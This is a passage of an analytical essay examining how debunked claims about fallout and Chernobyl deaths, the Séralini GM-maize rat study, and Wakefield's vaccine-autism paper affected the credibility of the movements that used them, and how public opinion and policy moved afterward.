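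In this first episode, a hundredfold exaggeration did the movement little visible harm, and the public body that could have benefited from the correction lost credibility instead. Sternglass himself suffered more. After he extended his claims to power plants, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Critique of "Infant Mortality and Nuclear Power Generation"* argued that he had reached "invalid conclusions" about both doses and deaths, and the Public Health Service agreed. When he blamed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 430 infant deaths, Tamplin, by then at an environmental group, was among his critics. Scientists mostly stopped taking Sternglass seriously, but the movement had other experts.

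Gofman was right to correct an exaggeration, but he became less reliable with time and began to exaggerate too. He later said that Sternglass "may have been right". In 1981, he put the risk at one cancer death for every 268 person-rads, a measure of dose added up over a population, and he later predicted nearly a million cancers from Chernobyl. Reason's *The Magical Malignancy Multiplying Machine*, a hostile review of Gofman's book, complained that he considered virtually every other expert wrong.

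Researchers still disagree about how many people the fallout killed. In a table based partly on government figures, IEER, a research group critical of the nuclear industry, puts American cancer deaths at about 17,000. Meyers (2021), in *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy*, compared death rates in American counties that received different amounts of fallout from the Nevada tests, a much better method than extending a curve. He concluded that the tests caused hundreds of thousands of premature deaths among people of all ages. Körblein's own analysis revives Sternglass's thesis and estimates some 569,000 excess infant deaths between 1950 and 2000, but he admits that no one can verify what the trend would have been without the tests. Sternglass's argument was certainly weak, since his method couldn't support his claim, but it is harder to say how far the claim was false.

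### How estimates of the Chernobyl death toll came to differ

In September 2005, the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, announced that "up to 4000 people" could eventually die of radiation from the accident. About 50 workers and nine children had already died, and the rest of the figure was a prediction. WHO's press release, *Chernobyl* (2005), explains further down that the figure covers only about 600,000 people: 200,000 emergency workers, 116,000 evacuees and 270,000 residents of the most contaminated areas. Its opening sentence doesn't mention this limit. *Chernobyl's death toll*, published by openDemocracy, quoted that sentence and answered that "it wasn't true". Officials correcting exaggerated death tolls had thus published a misleading number themselves, and their critics used it effectively against them.

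Other researchers included larger populations. A WHO expert group added about 5,000 deaths among several million residents of less contaminated areas, for a total of about 9,000. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues covered most of Europe in a 2006 paper in the *International Journal of Cancer* and predicted about 16,000 deaths by 2065. The highest figure comes from a book by the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and two Belarusian colleagues, Vassily and Alexey Nesterenko, which the New York Academy of Sciences published in English in 2009.

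| Estimate | People counted | Deaths | Causes and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum | 600,000 with the highest doses | Up to 4,000 | Mostly cancer, over their lifetimes |
| WHO expert group | The same, plus several million in other contaminated areas | About 9,000 | Mostly cancer, over their lifetimes |
| Cardis and colleagues | More than 500 million Europeans | About 16,000 (range 6,700 to 38,000) | Cancer, to 2065 |
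| Yablokov and colleagues | The world | 985,000 | All causes, to 2004 |

The first three differ mainly in whom they include. Under the linear no-threshold rule, a tiny dose to a huge population can kill as many people as a large dose to a small one. The standard assumption is roughly 0.05 deaths per sievert (100 rem), however many people share the dose. If a million people each receive a thousandth of a sievert, their doses add up to 1,000 person-sieverts and the rule predicts about 50 deaths, but the true number is zero if doses that small do no harm.

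Körblein cites a UN estimate of 600,000 person-sieverts for Chernobyl's total dose to the world. The standard assumption of 0.05 deaths per person-sievert gives 30,000 deaths. A 2006 report for the European Greens by Ian Fairlie and David Sumner estimated 30,000 to 60,000. Gofman's figure of one death per 268 person-rads gives about 224,000 for the same UN dose. A toll of 985,000 would require about 1.6 deaths per person-sievert, over thirty times the standard assumption, and all of those deaths would have to occur by 2004.

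Yablokov and his colleagues instead compared death rates in more and less contaminated regions, attributed the difference to the accident, and extended the result to other countries. They also drew on thousands of local studies, many in Russian and Ukrainian, which Western scientists had mostly ignored. According to Goldstein and Stawkowski, the anthropologist Adriana Petryna argued that Western experts dismissed such studies because they thought local political and economic conditions had compromised them. Still, death rates rose across much of the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, as incomes collapsed and heavy drinking spread, and anyone comparing regions can easily mistake the effects of differences in income or drinking for those of radiation. Reviewers also objected that the book counted diseases with no established link to radiation and did not relate illnesses to the doses people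 had received. One of them, Mikhail Balonov, judged the book worse than useless, because only specialists would notice its bias. Balonov had been the Chernobyl Forum's scientific secretary, so he was also defending his own work, but that doesn't weaken the objection about doses.

Researchers can rule out the largest effects in the places they have studied by direct observation, but they can't tell whether the smaller estimates are right. About 150,000 of the Forum's 600,000 people would die of cancer anyway, and 4,000 more deaths would increase that by only about 3 percent. *Cancers after Chornobyl* reports 450 thyroid cancers among 360,700 Ukrainians from contaminated areas, compared with about 348 expected, but no overall excess of solid cancers. In *Chernobyl at 40 years*, Gale (2026), a physician who treated victims in 1986, calls the competing predictions "fundamentally unverifiable",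 though he accepts about 7,000 extra thyroid cancers in young people, fewer than ten of them fatal.

A campaigner could therefore have defended a figure of 30,000 deaths, and perhaps 60,000, if they presented it as a prediction from a disputed rule. The larger number also harmed people. The Forum found that myths about radiation had contributed to a "paralyzing fatalism" among people in the affected areas, and it considered the effect on mental health the accident's largest public health problem. Soviet secrecy and the forced relocations also contributed heavily, so anti-nuclear campaigners are only partly to blame.

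### Monbiot's break with Caldicott

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in Japan. Ten days later, the British environmental writer George Monbiot announced in the *Guardian* that the accident had led him to support nuclear power. He reasoned that the disaster had hit an old plant with poor safety features, yet as far as anyone knew, no one had received a lethal dose of radiation. He also argued that coal did more harm than nuclear power, even when nothing went wrong.

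At the end of the month, he debated Helen Caldicott, an Australian physician and one of the movement's best-known speakers, then asked her for the sources behind her claims. In a second column, on 5 April, he wrote that she had sent him newspaper articles, press releases and an advertisement, but no scientific papers. She had also urged him to read a National Academy of Sciences report, which he said contradicted her. He attacked the 985,000 figure too, and reported that, according to the New York Academy of Sciences, nobody had peer-reviewed the translated book. He accused the movement of misleading the world about radiation and compared its habits with those of climate change deniers.

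Caldicott replied in the *Guardian* six days later. She argued that Monbiot, a journalist, had overlooked the difference between external radiation and radioactive particles that people inhale or swallow, which can irradiate nearby tissue for years. She cited the National Academy of Sciences' finding that no dose is safe. She also defended the Yablokov book as a rare survey of about 5,000 studies, and thought Monbiot arrogant for dismissing so much research from the countries that had suffered most. She had already argued that an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency kept the WHO from speaking freely about radiation.

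Some of this was right. Particles inside the body do behave differently, and most scientists, including Gale, accept that small doses carry some risk. But the rule that no dose is safe predicts tens of thousands of deaths from Chernobyl, so it can't support an estimate of nearly a million. Official estimates also include the effects of particles inside the body, such as the thyroid cancers in children who drank contaminated milk.

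Monbiot had changed his mind about nuclear power two weeks before he published his complaint about Caldicott's sources, so his conversion is poor evidence that a debunking makes people change sides. He did lose trust in the movement over the sources, and he then used his column to tell other environmentalists, whose trust also matters to a movement.

### Opinion and policy since 2011

Opposition to nuclear power in the United States grew in the years after the debunkings, though it should have weakened if they had lost the movement much public support. Gallup found that 62 percent of Americans favored nuclear energy in 2010 and 57 percent in early March 2011, just before Fukushima. Support was again 57 percent a year later, fell to 44 percent by 2016, and recovered to 61 percent by 2025. These polls can't isolate a loss of credibility, but they make a large and immediate one unlikely.

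The movement's greatest victory also came while its figures were under attack. Germany first decided to give up nuclear power around 2000, under a government that included the Greens. Angela Merkel's government extended the life of the reactors in 2010, then reversed itself after Fukushima, closing the oldest ones at once and setting a deadline of 2022 for the rest. Seeing an accident on television evidently influenced the decision more than the dispute about the death toll of an earlier one.

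German opinion later turned against the phase-out. When the last three reactors closed in April 2023, 59 percent of respondents in a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought the decision was wrong. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine and cut its gas deliveries to Germany, and energy prices had soared. The government had kept the reactors running for a few extra months because of the shortage. Belgium's government cited the invasion when it extended the life of two reactors in 2022, and in 2025 the Belgian parliament repealed its phase-out law.

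Climate policy and rising electricity demand also favored nuclear power. At the UN climate conference in December 2023, more than 20 countries pledged to work toward tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from an undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner would restart, to help supply Microsoft's data centers. All of these pressures grew shortly before or during the recovery in support, whereas the Forum's estimate and Monbiot's attack on Caldicott came earlier, in 2005 and 2011. Energy prices, security, climate and demand therefore explain the recovery better than the movement's lost credibility does.

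The bad arguments may still have had a delayed effect. A voter who believes that Chernobyl killed a million people will probably accept a high gas bill rather than nuclear power, while one who has heard that the number is wrong may drop their opposition sooner. The debunking would then matter only once something else had made nuclear power attractive. No poll has tested this directly, and it could explain at most part of the change, since many people have surely never heard of Yablokov or the Forum.

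The old dispute does seem more visible in American regulation. *Nuclear Power Reforms* describes President Trump's orders to speed up reactor approvals and rewrite radiation safety rules, which may loosen exposure limits. It notes that Calabrese strongly supports these policies. He has spent years arguing that regulators adopted the linear no-threshold rule on bad science, and his account includes Gofman and Tamplin's mistakes. If regulators abandon the rule, the movement will lose the scientific basis for its modest estimates as well as its extravagant ones. But the orders were meant to get reactors built quickly, and an administration with that aim had reason to attack the limits regardless of what Gofman and Tamplin did in 1969.

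### The case that did not rest on death tolls

The movement's strongest reply is that it never depended on these numbers. Campaigners also objected to the risk of accidents, the lack of permanent storage for nuclear waste, the cost of reactors and the spread of nuclear weapons. They have often been right about cost. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which began operating in 2023 and 2024, were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion.

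Gale wants the United States to reconsider nuclear power for the sake of the climate, but he thinks its greatest dangers are reactors that produce material for weapons and reactors that become military targets. He points to Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine and to the Russian drone that damaged the structure enclosing the ruined Chernobyl reactor. These concerns would be the same whether Chernobyl killed 4,000 people or 985,000.

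The reply works less well for accidents. People fear a meltdown largely because of how many people it might kill, so an estimate of Chernobyl's toll that is thirty times too high makes the next accident seem thirty times worse. It also distorts the comparison with coal, whose mines alone kill an estimated 10,000 people a year, according to Gale. Gofman had a similar difficulty. In a 1979 passage reprinted in Reason's *Radiation Fantasies*, he wrote that his opposition did "not depend on the occurrence of major nuclear power plant accidents", because no one would ever contain radioactive material well enough. But how well it must be contained depends on how many people a small leak would kill, and on that question he was further from other experts in 1979 than he had been ten years earlier.

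## The campaign against genetically modified crops and the Séralini rat study

Environmental groups have campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops since the 1990s. Most of these crops contain a gene from another species, which lets them survive a weedkiller or makes them poisonous to insects. Opponents object that a few companies own the seeds, that farmers spray more weedkiller on the crops, and that the food might be unsafe. In September 2012, French researchers published the most famous evidence for the claim that the food is unsafe, including photographs of rats with enormous tumors.

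### Ten rats in each group

Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen, studied NK603, a maize that the American company Monsanto had engineered to survive its own weedkiller, Roundup. Monsanto had fed it to rats for 90 days. Séralini's team ran its study for two years, about as long as these rats live. *Long term toxicity of a Roundup herbicide* (Séralini, Clair and colleagues, 2012) reports the experiment, in which 100 male and 100 female rats were split into groups of ten. For each sex, one group ate ordinary maize and served as the control. Six groups ate a diet with 11, 22 or 33 percent GM maize, either sprayed with Roundup or unsprayed, and three ate ordinary maize but drank water containing Roundup.

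The team reported that two to three times as many females died in the treated groups as in the control group, mostly because of mammary tumors. Before the average lifespan of the control females had passed, two of the ten controls had died, compared with seven of ten females in the GM groups with the most deaths.

A gap that wide can arise by luck. Suppose nine of twenty rats will die early whatever they eat, and we divide them all at random into two groups of ten. The deaths will split at least as unevenly as seven to two about 7 percent of the time. Researchers usually want that probability to be below 5 percent, and this was one of the widest gaps among nine comparisons. With 50 rats in each group and the same death rates, the probability of a gap at least that wide would be far below one in a thousand.

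The choice of rat made the tumors even harder to interpret, because Sprague-Dawley rats often develop tumors as they age. The biologist and blogger PZ Myers, cited in Food Safety News' *Controversial Seralini GMO Study Retracted from Journal* (2013), said that up to 70 percent of males and 87 percent of females get cancer naturally. *Republished study* (Séralini, Clair and colleagues, 2014), which reissued the paper two years after it first appeared, lists mammary tumors in five of the ten control females. Its figures for the other groups add up to 72 of 90 females.

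All nine comparisons used the same ten control females, so an unusually healthy control group would have made every treatment look dangerous. If the treatments did nothing, ten rats picked at random from the hundred would include five or fewer with tumors about one time in twenty. The team examined 34 organs and 56 other parameters, and anyone who looks at that many outcomes will find some one-in-twenty results. The tumor result might be worth following up if it were the only thing they had measured.

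Larger doses also didn't do more harm. Nine of ten females had mammary tumors when their water contained 50 nanograms per liter of glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, and so did nine of ten when it contained 45 million times as much. Séralini and his colleagues suggested that Roundup disrupts hormones, and that chemicals that do so can be as harmful at low doses as at high ones. Some chemicals do behave this way, but the same pattern would appear if Roundup had no effect and the rats got tumors because they were old.

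### How the results reached the public

Séralini told *Nature* that more rats would have given the study more statistical power, and that he hadn't designed it to compare tumor rates because he didn't expect a difference. But he promoted the tumors as his main finding, with a book and a film. Reporters could see the paper early only if they signed an agreement not to discuss it with other scientists before publication. In *From Darwinius to GMOs* (2012), the science writer Carl Zimmer scolded journalists for letting themselves be used this way.

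The first reports therefore contained little outside criticism. The French weekly *Le Nouvel Observateur*, which had exclusive access, announced, "Yes, GMOs are poisons!" A French analysis, *Gilles Éric Séralini ou la transgression des médiations « traditionnelles » du savoir*, counted about 465 press mentions within a week.

Governments reacted almost as fast. France's prime minister promised to seek a European ban if the results held up, and Russia suspended imports of NK603. In November, Kenya's cabinet banned all GM food imports after the public health minister cited the study. *Scientific Assessments Dismiss Séralini's Claims about Health Effects of GM Crops*, published by ISAAA, a group that promotes biotechnology, describes an open letter in which researchers and farmers' organizations criticized politicians for acting hastily. Kenya kept its ban until October 2022, almost nine years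 after the journal retracted the study.

The study also entered American debates over labeling, but Californians narrowly rejected mandatory GM labels that November. A copy of the paper is among the Oregon legislature's committee documents.

Most experts rejected the study. Six French national academies condemned it jointly in October. In November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published its final review, *Séralini et al. study conclusions not supported by data*. It found the conclusions scientifically unsound and saw no need to reconsider its approval of NK603. National agencies across the EU broadly agreed, but the Greens in the European Parliament objected in *EFSA jeopardises public confidence* (2012) that the scientists who had approved the maize were now judging the evidence against it.

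Even Marion Nestle, a nutritionist who has spent much of her career criticizing food companies, doubted the study. In *What’s up with the retraction of the Séralini feeding-GMO-corn-to-rats study?* (2013), she pointed to the small groups, the lack of a dose effect and the possibility that the results were due to chance.

### The retraction and the authors' defense

On 28 November 2013, the journal retracted the paper after Séralini refused to withdraw it. The publisher's statement, *Elsevier Announces Article Retraction from Journal Food and Chemical Toxicology*, called the results "inconclusive" but "not incorrect", and the editor, A. Wallace Hayes, found no fraud. The campaign group GMWatch responded with *Journal retraction of Séralini study is illicit, unscientific, and unethical* (2013).

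Séralini, Mesnage and colleagues (2014), in *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment*, gave a fuller defense. They had used the same strain of rat as Monsanto and taken blood from the same number of animals, since Monsanto sampled only ten of the twenty rats in each group. This is a fair answer to complaints about the blood tests, but not to complaints about the tumors, because Monsanto's rats were too young to have many. The team also argued that they had set out to study toxicity, not cancer, and had never used the word "cancer" in the paper. That explains why they did not use the 50 rats per sex and group that international guidelines require for a cancer study, but it also means they had no good basis for presenting tumors as the main result.

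They had a better point about Monsanto's research, arguing that if ten rats are too few to show that a food is harmful, ten are certainly too few to show that it is safe. A small study that finds no harm is weak evidence of safety, but regulators had also compared the maize's chemical composition with that of ordinary maize and assessed the protein made by the added gene. At most, the argument shows that neither rat study settled the question.

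The complaint about the retraction was stronger. Journals usually retract papers for misconduct or serious error, and they routinely publish inconclusive results. An editorial in *Environmental Health Perspectives* called the decision a "dangerous erosion" of peer review. After the study appeared, the journal had given a new editorial post to Richard Goodman, a former Monsanto employee who had written to complain about the study. In 2017, documents from American lawsuits showed that Monsanto staff had encouraged scientists to write critical letters to the journal. Hayes had signed a consulting agreement with the company around the time the study came out, though he said Monsanto had played no part in the retraction.

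The people who benefited from a correct criticism gave the public a reason to distrust it, as with the Atomic Energy Commission and Gofman. Campaigners could now talk about Monsanto's influence instead of the rat study.

Another journal, *Environmental Sciences Europe*, republished the paper in June 2014. An editor's note warned readers not to take the republication as an appraisal of the paper's content, and the editor in chief told a reporter that the reviewers had checked only that the scientific content was unchanged. But Séralini's supporters presented the republication as a vindication. *Seralini GMO Study Republished* (The NESS, 2014) reports that his website announced the study had passed a third peer review. *Seralini republished*, in the environmental magazine The Ecologist, said the study had "arguably prevailed" through the most thorough review any GM study had faced.

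### Larger feeding studies

The European Union and the French government then paid for bigger and more careful studies. The EU project GRACE fed rats another Monsanto maize, MON810, in trials of 90 days and one year. The French project GMO90+ tested both MON810 and NK603 for six months. A second EU project, G-TwYST, came closest to repeating Séralini's experiment. It fed rats NK603, sprayed or unsprayed, for up to two years, with 50 animals of each sex in each group to look for tumors. The last results appeared in 2018 and 2019, and none of the projects found harm from eating the maize.

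The later studies used Wistar rats, which develop fewer tumors than Sprague-Dawley rats, so Séralini's supporters could object that nobody had repeated his experiment exactly. But extra tumors are easier to detect in a strain that naturally develops fewer. The claim that NK603 causes tumors was weak in 2012, and by 2019 it had been shown to be false.

None of the three projects gave rats Roundup in their drinking water, and the herbicide's safety is still disputed. In 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic", while EFSA and the US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed. In 2025, Italy's Ramazzini Institute reported more tumors in rats exposed to glyphosate from before birth, in groups of about 50. The same year, a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had declared Roundup safe, partly because of evidence that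 Monsanto employees had helped write it. Séralini's experiment was still too small to detect such effects reliably, but these findings show why it is a mistake to treat its failure as proof that the herbicide is safe.

### Lynas and the Nobel laureates

In January 2013, four months after the study appeared, the British writer Mark Lynas told the Oxford Farming Conference that he was sorry for having torn up GM crops and helped start the campaign against them. He said that writing about climate change had taught him to check claims against scientific papers, and that his own claims about GM crops had failed that test. He had already criticized the green movement's position in a 2010 television documentary, so the Séralini affair can't have caused his change of mind. Monbiot's change of mind about nuclear power also came before the scandal that seems to explain it. Some of Lynas's former colleagues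 said he had exaggerated his importance in the movement.

Lynas's speech probably damaged the campaign more than his departure did. In a 2019 experiment, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues showed Americans a video of Lynas either explaining why he had changed his mind or simply arguing for GM crops. Viewers who heard about his conversion became more favorable to GM crops, apparently because they found the arguments stronger, not because they trusted him more.

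In June 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter urging Greenpeace to end its campaign against GM crops, and against Golden Rice in particular. Researchers engineered this rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, and many of them die. The laureates asked how many poor people would have to die before the world considered this "a crime against humanity".

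Greenpeace replied that nobody was blocking Golden Rice, and that the rice had failed as a solution and wasn't on sale after more than twenty years of research. It accused companies of promoting the rice to win approval for more profitable crops, and recommended varied diets instead. Greenpeace was right that the rice wasn't ready. The leading variety had yielded less than ordinary rice in field trials, and the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone argued that this explained the delay better than activism did. So the laureates also made a weak argument when they blamed Greenpeace for deaths that a finished crop might have prevented.

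Events also undercut Greenpeace's claim that nobody was blocking Golden Rice. Local protesters had already destroyed a trial field in the Philippines in 2013. In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow the rice commercially, but Greenpeace and the farmers' network MASIPAG challenged the approval in court. In April 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, along with one for an insect-resistant eggplant. The court relied on the precautionary principle, which allows Philippine judges to protect health and the environment before the science is certain. In August it refused to reconsider.

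The laureates' letter is good evidence that many eminent scientists distrusted Greenpeace, but not of how many had trusted the group before. The letter evidently didn't persuade the judges, whose decision had more practical effect. Biotechnology groups have since tried to reach the courts directly. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a seminar for members of the judiciary, organized with an industry association, that included a visit to a seed plant.

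The ruling didn't stop the Philippines from approving other GM crops. In April 2026, the government cleared a rice with extra iron and zinc for commercial growing. MASIPAG objected again. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) lists the group's worries about health, weak safeguards, crop diversity and farmers' livelihoods.

### What the public thought

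If the Séralini affair had greatly reduced public trust in the movement, fewer people should have feared GM food after 2013. The EU's Eurobarometer surveys can't reliably show whether this happened, because the question changed between 2010 and 2019. In 2010, interviewers asked how worried people were about each item in turn, and 66 percent were worried about GM organisms in their food. In 2019, interviewers asked people to choose the topics that concerned them most from a long list, and 27 percent chose GM ingredients. Someone who was mildly worried about everything would have counted in the first survey but probably not in the second.

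American surveys have the same problem. The Pew Research Center found that 57 percent of Americans thought GM foods were unsafe in 2014, but only 38 percent did in a survey published in 2020. The later survey let people say they didn't know enough to judge, and about a third did. Pew also asked, in the same words each time, whether GM foods were better, worse or no different for health than other foods. The share who answered "worse" rose from 39 percent in 2016 to 51 percent in 2019.

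The most comparable figures therefore show that fear of GM food grew after the retraction, and even after results from the larger studies began to appear. Food companies were putting "non-GMO" labels on more and more products at the time, which may have contributed to the increase. The surveys can't rule out a small loss of trust offset by something else, but they show no sign of a large one.

Many opponents may also have been indifferent to the evidence. In a survey published in 2016, Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin found that 64 percent of Americans opposed GM food. Of those opponents, 71 percent agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how large the benefits or how small the risks. Someone who holds that view doesn't need a rat study to oppose GM food, and has no reason to stop opposing it when the study is discredited.

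### The European law of 2026

The EU had restricted GM crops since long before 2012, and it didn't loosen those restrictions after the study was debunked either. In March 2015, sixteen months after the retraction, it gave member states more freedom to ban the growing of GM crops, and 17 countries soon did so in all their territory. In recent years, EU farmers have grown only one GM crop, MON810 maize, mostly in Spain.

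The EU has since loosened its rules for gene-edited plants. With gene editing, breeders can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot (targeted mutagenesis) or insert a gene from a plant it could naturally cross with (cisgenesis). In 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that the existing GM law covered plants made with such new mutagenesis methods. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2025. According to the Commission, the EU adopted the law on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July, but the old rules cover these plants until the new ones start to apply on 17 July 2028.

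EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026) explains the two categories. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, and the law will treat them like conventional plants once officials have verified this. NGT-2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment, authorization and labels. Crops with genes from unrelated species stay entirely under the old rules. These include NK603, the maize that Séralini fed his rats, because it contains a gene from a bacterium.

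Supporters of the law mostly talked about what the new plants could do. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) promises resistance to drought and pests, higher yields, less pesticide and less dependence on imports. Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through Parliament, called the techniques "safe" and "science-based", but emphasized competitiveness and food security more. Farmers' organizations welcomed the decision for similar reasons. People could accept these arguments without having lost faith in the anti-GM movement over a rat study, and the distinction between gene editing and older methods let politicians relax the rules without disowning their past caution.

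Parliament also accepted several of the movement's other arguments. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't qualify for NGT-1, however small the genetic change. Organic farmers may not use any of the new plants. Companies may patent the plants, except for traits that occur in nature, but the law protects farmers' right to save and replant seed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* provides for an expert group on patents and an assessment of their effects.

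Concerns about herbicide-resistant weeds, corporate control of seed and patents never depended on Séralini's study, because feeding maize to rats can't test them. In 2016, the American National Academies concluded that GM foods were as safe as others, but in the same report it called herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. Four companies sell about half of the world's commercial seed. The objection to patents has limits, since companies also patent seeds that aren't genetically modified, and the owners of Golden Rice let poor farmers use it without paying royalties.

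Opponents are now trying to overturn the law in court. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported two cases in September 2026, one by the Slovak government and one by a group led by a German organic breeding association. Austria's GM-free food industry welcomed the Slovak case, and ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026) complained that NGT-1 foods will reach shoppers without labels or full traceability and that the law leaves liability questions open. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* still warns that the new plants can harm health, but it gives more attention to precaution and to the businesses that depend on keeping their crops GM-free.

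## The claim that vaccines cause autism

Critics of vaccination have claimed since the 1990s that vaccines cause autism, a developmental condition that affects how people communicate and behave. The claim became central to their movement because autism is far more serious than the sore arms and brief fevers that vaccines commonly cause. Some autism charities also adopted the claim, although they depended on it less, since funding research and supporting families is worthwhile whatever causes autism. When the evidence went against the claim, the largest autism charity eventually dropped it, while the vaccine critics kept changing it.

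### Wakefield's twelve children

In February 1998, Andrew Wakefield of the Royal Free Hospital in London and 12 co-authors published a paper in the *Lancet* about 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. In eight cases, the parents or a doctor linked the start of the child's symptoms to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. The paper stated, "We did not prove an association". But at a press conference, Wakefield recommended that children get three separate vaccines instead.

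The argument was weak even if every detail was accurate. British children usually get MMR early in their second year, which is also when many parents first notice signs of autism. Suppose 600,000 children are vaccinated each year, 1 percent of them develop autism, and parents first notice signs at random times during the child's second year. About 230 families a year would see the first signs within two weeks of the injection by coincidence. Wakefield reported eight such cases and had no comparison group.

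In February 2004, the journalist Brian Deer reported in the *Sunday Times* that Wakefield had taken money from a lawyer who was preparing to sue the vaccine's manufacturers, and that some of the children in the study were involved in the case. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation the next month. In January 2010, Britain's General Medical Council found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly. The *Lancet* retracted the paper days later, and the council struck him off the medical register that May.

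For a 2011 series in the medical journal *BMJ*, Deer then compared the paper with the children's medical records. *Fraud Behind the MMR Scare*, a summary by the pro-vaccination group Immunize.org, describes how he showed that the apparent link had been manufactured. The paper listed nine children with regressive autism, in which a child loses skills, but three of them had no autism diagnosis. It also described all 12 children as normal before vaccination, although five had already shown developmental problems.

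England's vaccination records show how parents responded:

| Year | Children in England who had MMR by their second birthday |
|---|---|
| 1995–96 | 92% |
| 1997–98 | 91% |
| 2003–04 | 80% |
| 2009–10 | 88% |
| 2013–14 | 93% |
| 2023–24 | 89% |

Vaccination coverage began to recover soon after Deer's first report, six years before the retraction. Press interest in the scare had already peaked by then, so his report may not have contributed much to the recovery. After the false alarm, coverage in England took about a decade to recover fully from its low point. The later decline began after 2014, too late for Wakefield to be the main cause.

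Some of the harm outlasted the belief. Many children who missed the vaccine around 2000 never caught up, and measles spread among teenagers in and around Swansea, in Wales, in 2012 and 2013. Doctors reported about 1,200 cases, and one man died.

### From MMR to mercury, vaccine numbers and aluminum

The largest study to test the MMR claim on a whole population came from Denmark, where national registers record both vaccinations and diagnoses. In 2019, Anders Hviid and colleagues reported on 657,461 children, of whom 6,517 had been diagnosed with autism. Vaccinated children were 7 percent less likely to be diagnosed than unvaccinated ones. The data are consistent with anything from a 15 percent reduction to a 2 percent increase, so they don't suggest that the vaccine protects against autism, but they make a substantial increase in risk unlikely. The researchers also looked separately at children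 who had autistic siblings, in case the vaccine harmed only those already at risk, and found no increase among them either.

By then many critics had moved on to thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury. *Microbial structure and function in infant and juvenile rhesus macaques* notes that American babies in the 1990s commonly received up to 187.5 micrograms of ethylmercury by the age of six months. In July 1999, American health officials and pediatricians asked manufacturers to remove thimerosal as a precaution, but many parents took the removal as an admission of guilt. According to Barrett (2015), in *Pediatric Vaccines and Neurodevelopment*, early estimates of the danger assumed that ethylmercury resembled methylmercury, a known poison to the nervous system, and later research disproved this.

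The claim that thimerosal causes autism was separate from the earlier claim about MMR, which never contained thimerosal. It was also easy to test. Denmark stopped using thimerosal in 1992 and the United States had removed it from nearly all routine childhood vaccines by 2001, yet autism diagnoses kept rising in both countries. In 2003, Hviid and colleagues compared Danish children who had received a whooping cough vaccine containing thimerosal with those who had received the same vaccine without it. Among 467,450 children, those who got thimerosal were no more likely to develop autism.

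*Methodological Issues and Evidence of Malfeasance in Research*, a 2014 paper by critics of thimerosal, claimed that more than 165 studies had found it harmful. By the paper's own count, only 16 of them specifically examined infants or children, and some of those concerned allergic reactions or poisoning. Seven reported tics, speech delays, autism or similar disorders, so most of the 165 studies didn't bear on whether thimerosal causes autism. David Geier, one of the critics, began working on the same question for the US health department in 2025.

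Another version of the claim was that children get too many vaccines too soon. In 2013, Frank DeStefano and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared 256 children with autism and 752 without. They counted antigens, the parts of a vaccine that the immune system responds to, and found that both groups had received about the same number. Because newer vaccines contain fewer antigens, the full schedule in 2013 exposed a child to at most 315 of them by age two, down from several thousand in the late 1990s. Autism diagnoses rose over the same period.

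Critics now often blame aluminum salts, which manufacturers add to some vaccines to strengthen the immune response. A Danish team that again included Hviid tested this in 2025 on 1,224,176 children, comparing those who received more aluminum by age two with those who received less. Each additional milligram was associated with a 7 percent lower rate of neurodevelopmental disorders, a group that includes autism. Aluminum probably doesn't prevent autism, since parents already worried about a child's development may delay vaccines, which would produce the same pattern.

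| Suspected cause | Main test | Size | Rate of autism in the more exposed children |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR | Denmark, 2019 | 657,461 children | 7% lower (15% lower to 2% higher) |
| Thimerosal | Denmark, 2003 | 467,450 children | 15% lower (40% lower to 20% higher) |
| Number of antigens | United States, 2013 | 1,008 children | No measurable difference |
| Aluminum | Denmark, 2025 | 1,224,176 children | 7% lower per milligram for all neurodevelopmental disorders (10% to 3% lower) |

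Robert F. Kennedy Jr., by then US health secretary, demanded that the journal retract the aluminum study, partly because it had no unvaccinated control group. The journal refused. The study was limited in this respect, since only about 15,000 of the children had received no aluminum. But if aluminum caused autism, children who received more of it should usually have been diagnosed more often than children who received less, and they weren't.

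SafeMinds, a group founded by parents who suspected that mercury caused autism, helped pay for a study of 79 infant monkeys. Different groups of monkeys received the American vaccine schedule of the 1990s with thimerosal, the larger 2008 schedule, MMR alone, thimerosal-containing vaccines without MMR, or saltwater injections. *Examination of the Safety of Pediatric Vaccine Schedules* (Curtis, Liberato and colleagues, 2015) reported no harm to the vaccinated monkeys' learning or social behavior. Later that year, Bharathi Gadad and colleagues reported that the vaccines had caused neither autism-like behavior nor the brain changes they looked for. SafeMinds did not accept the result and asked for more analysis of the data. Its president suggested that a few animals might have reacted badly without changing the average.

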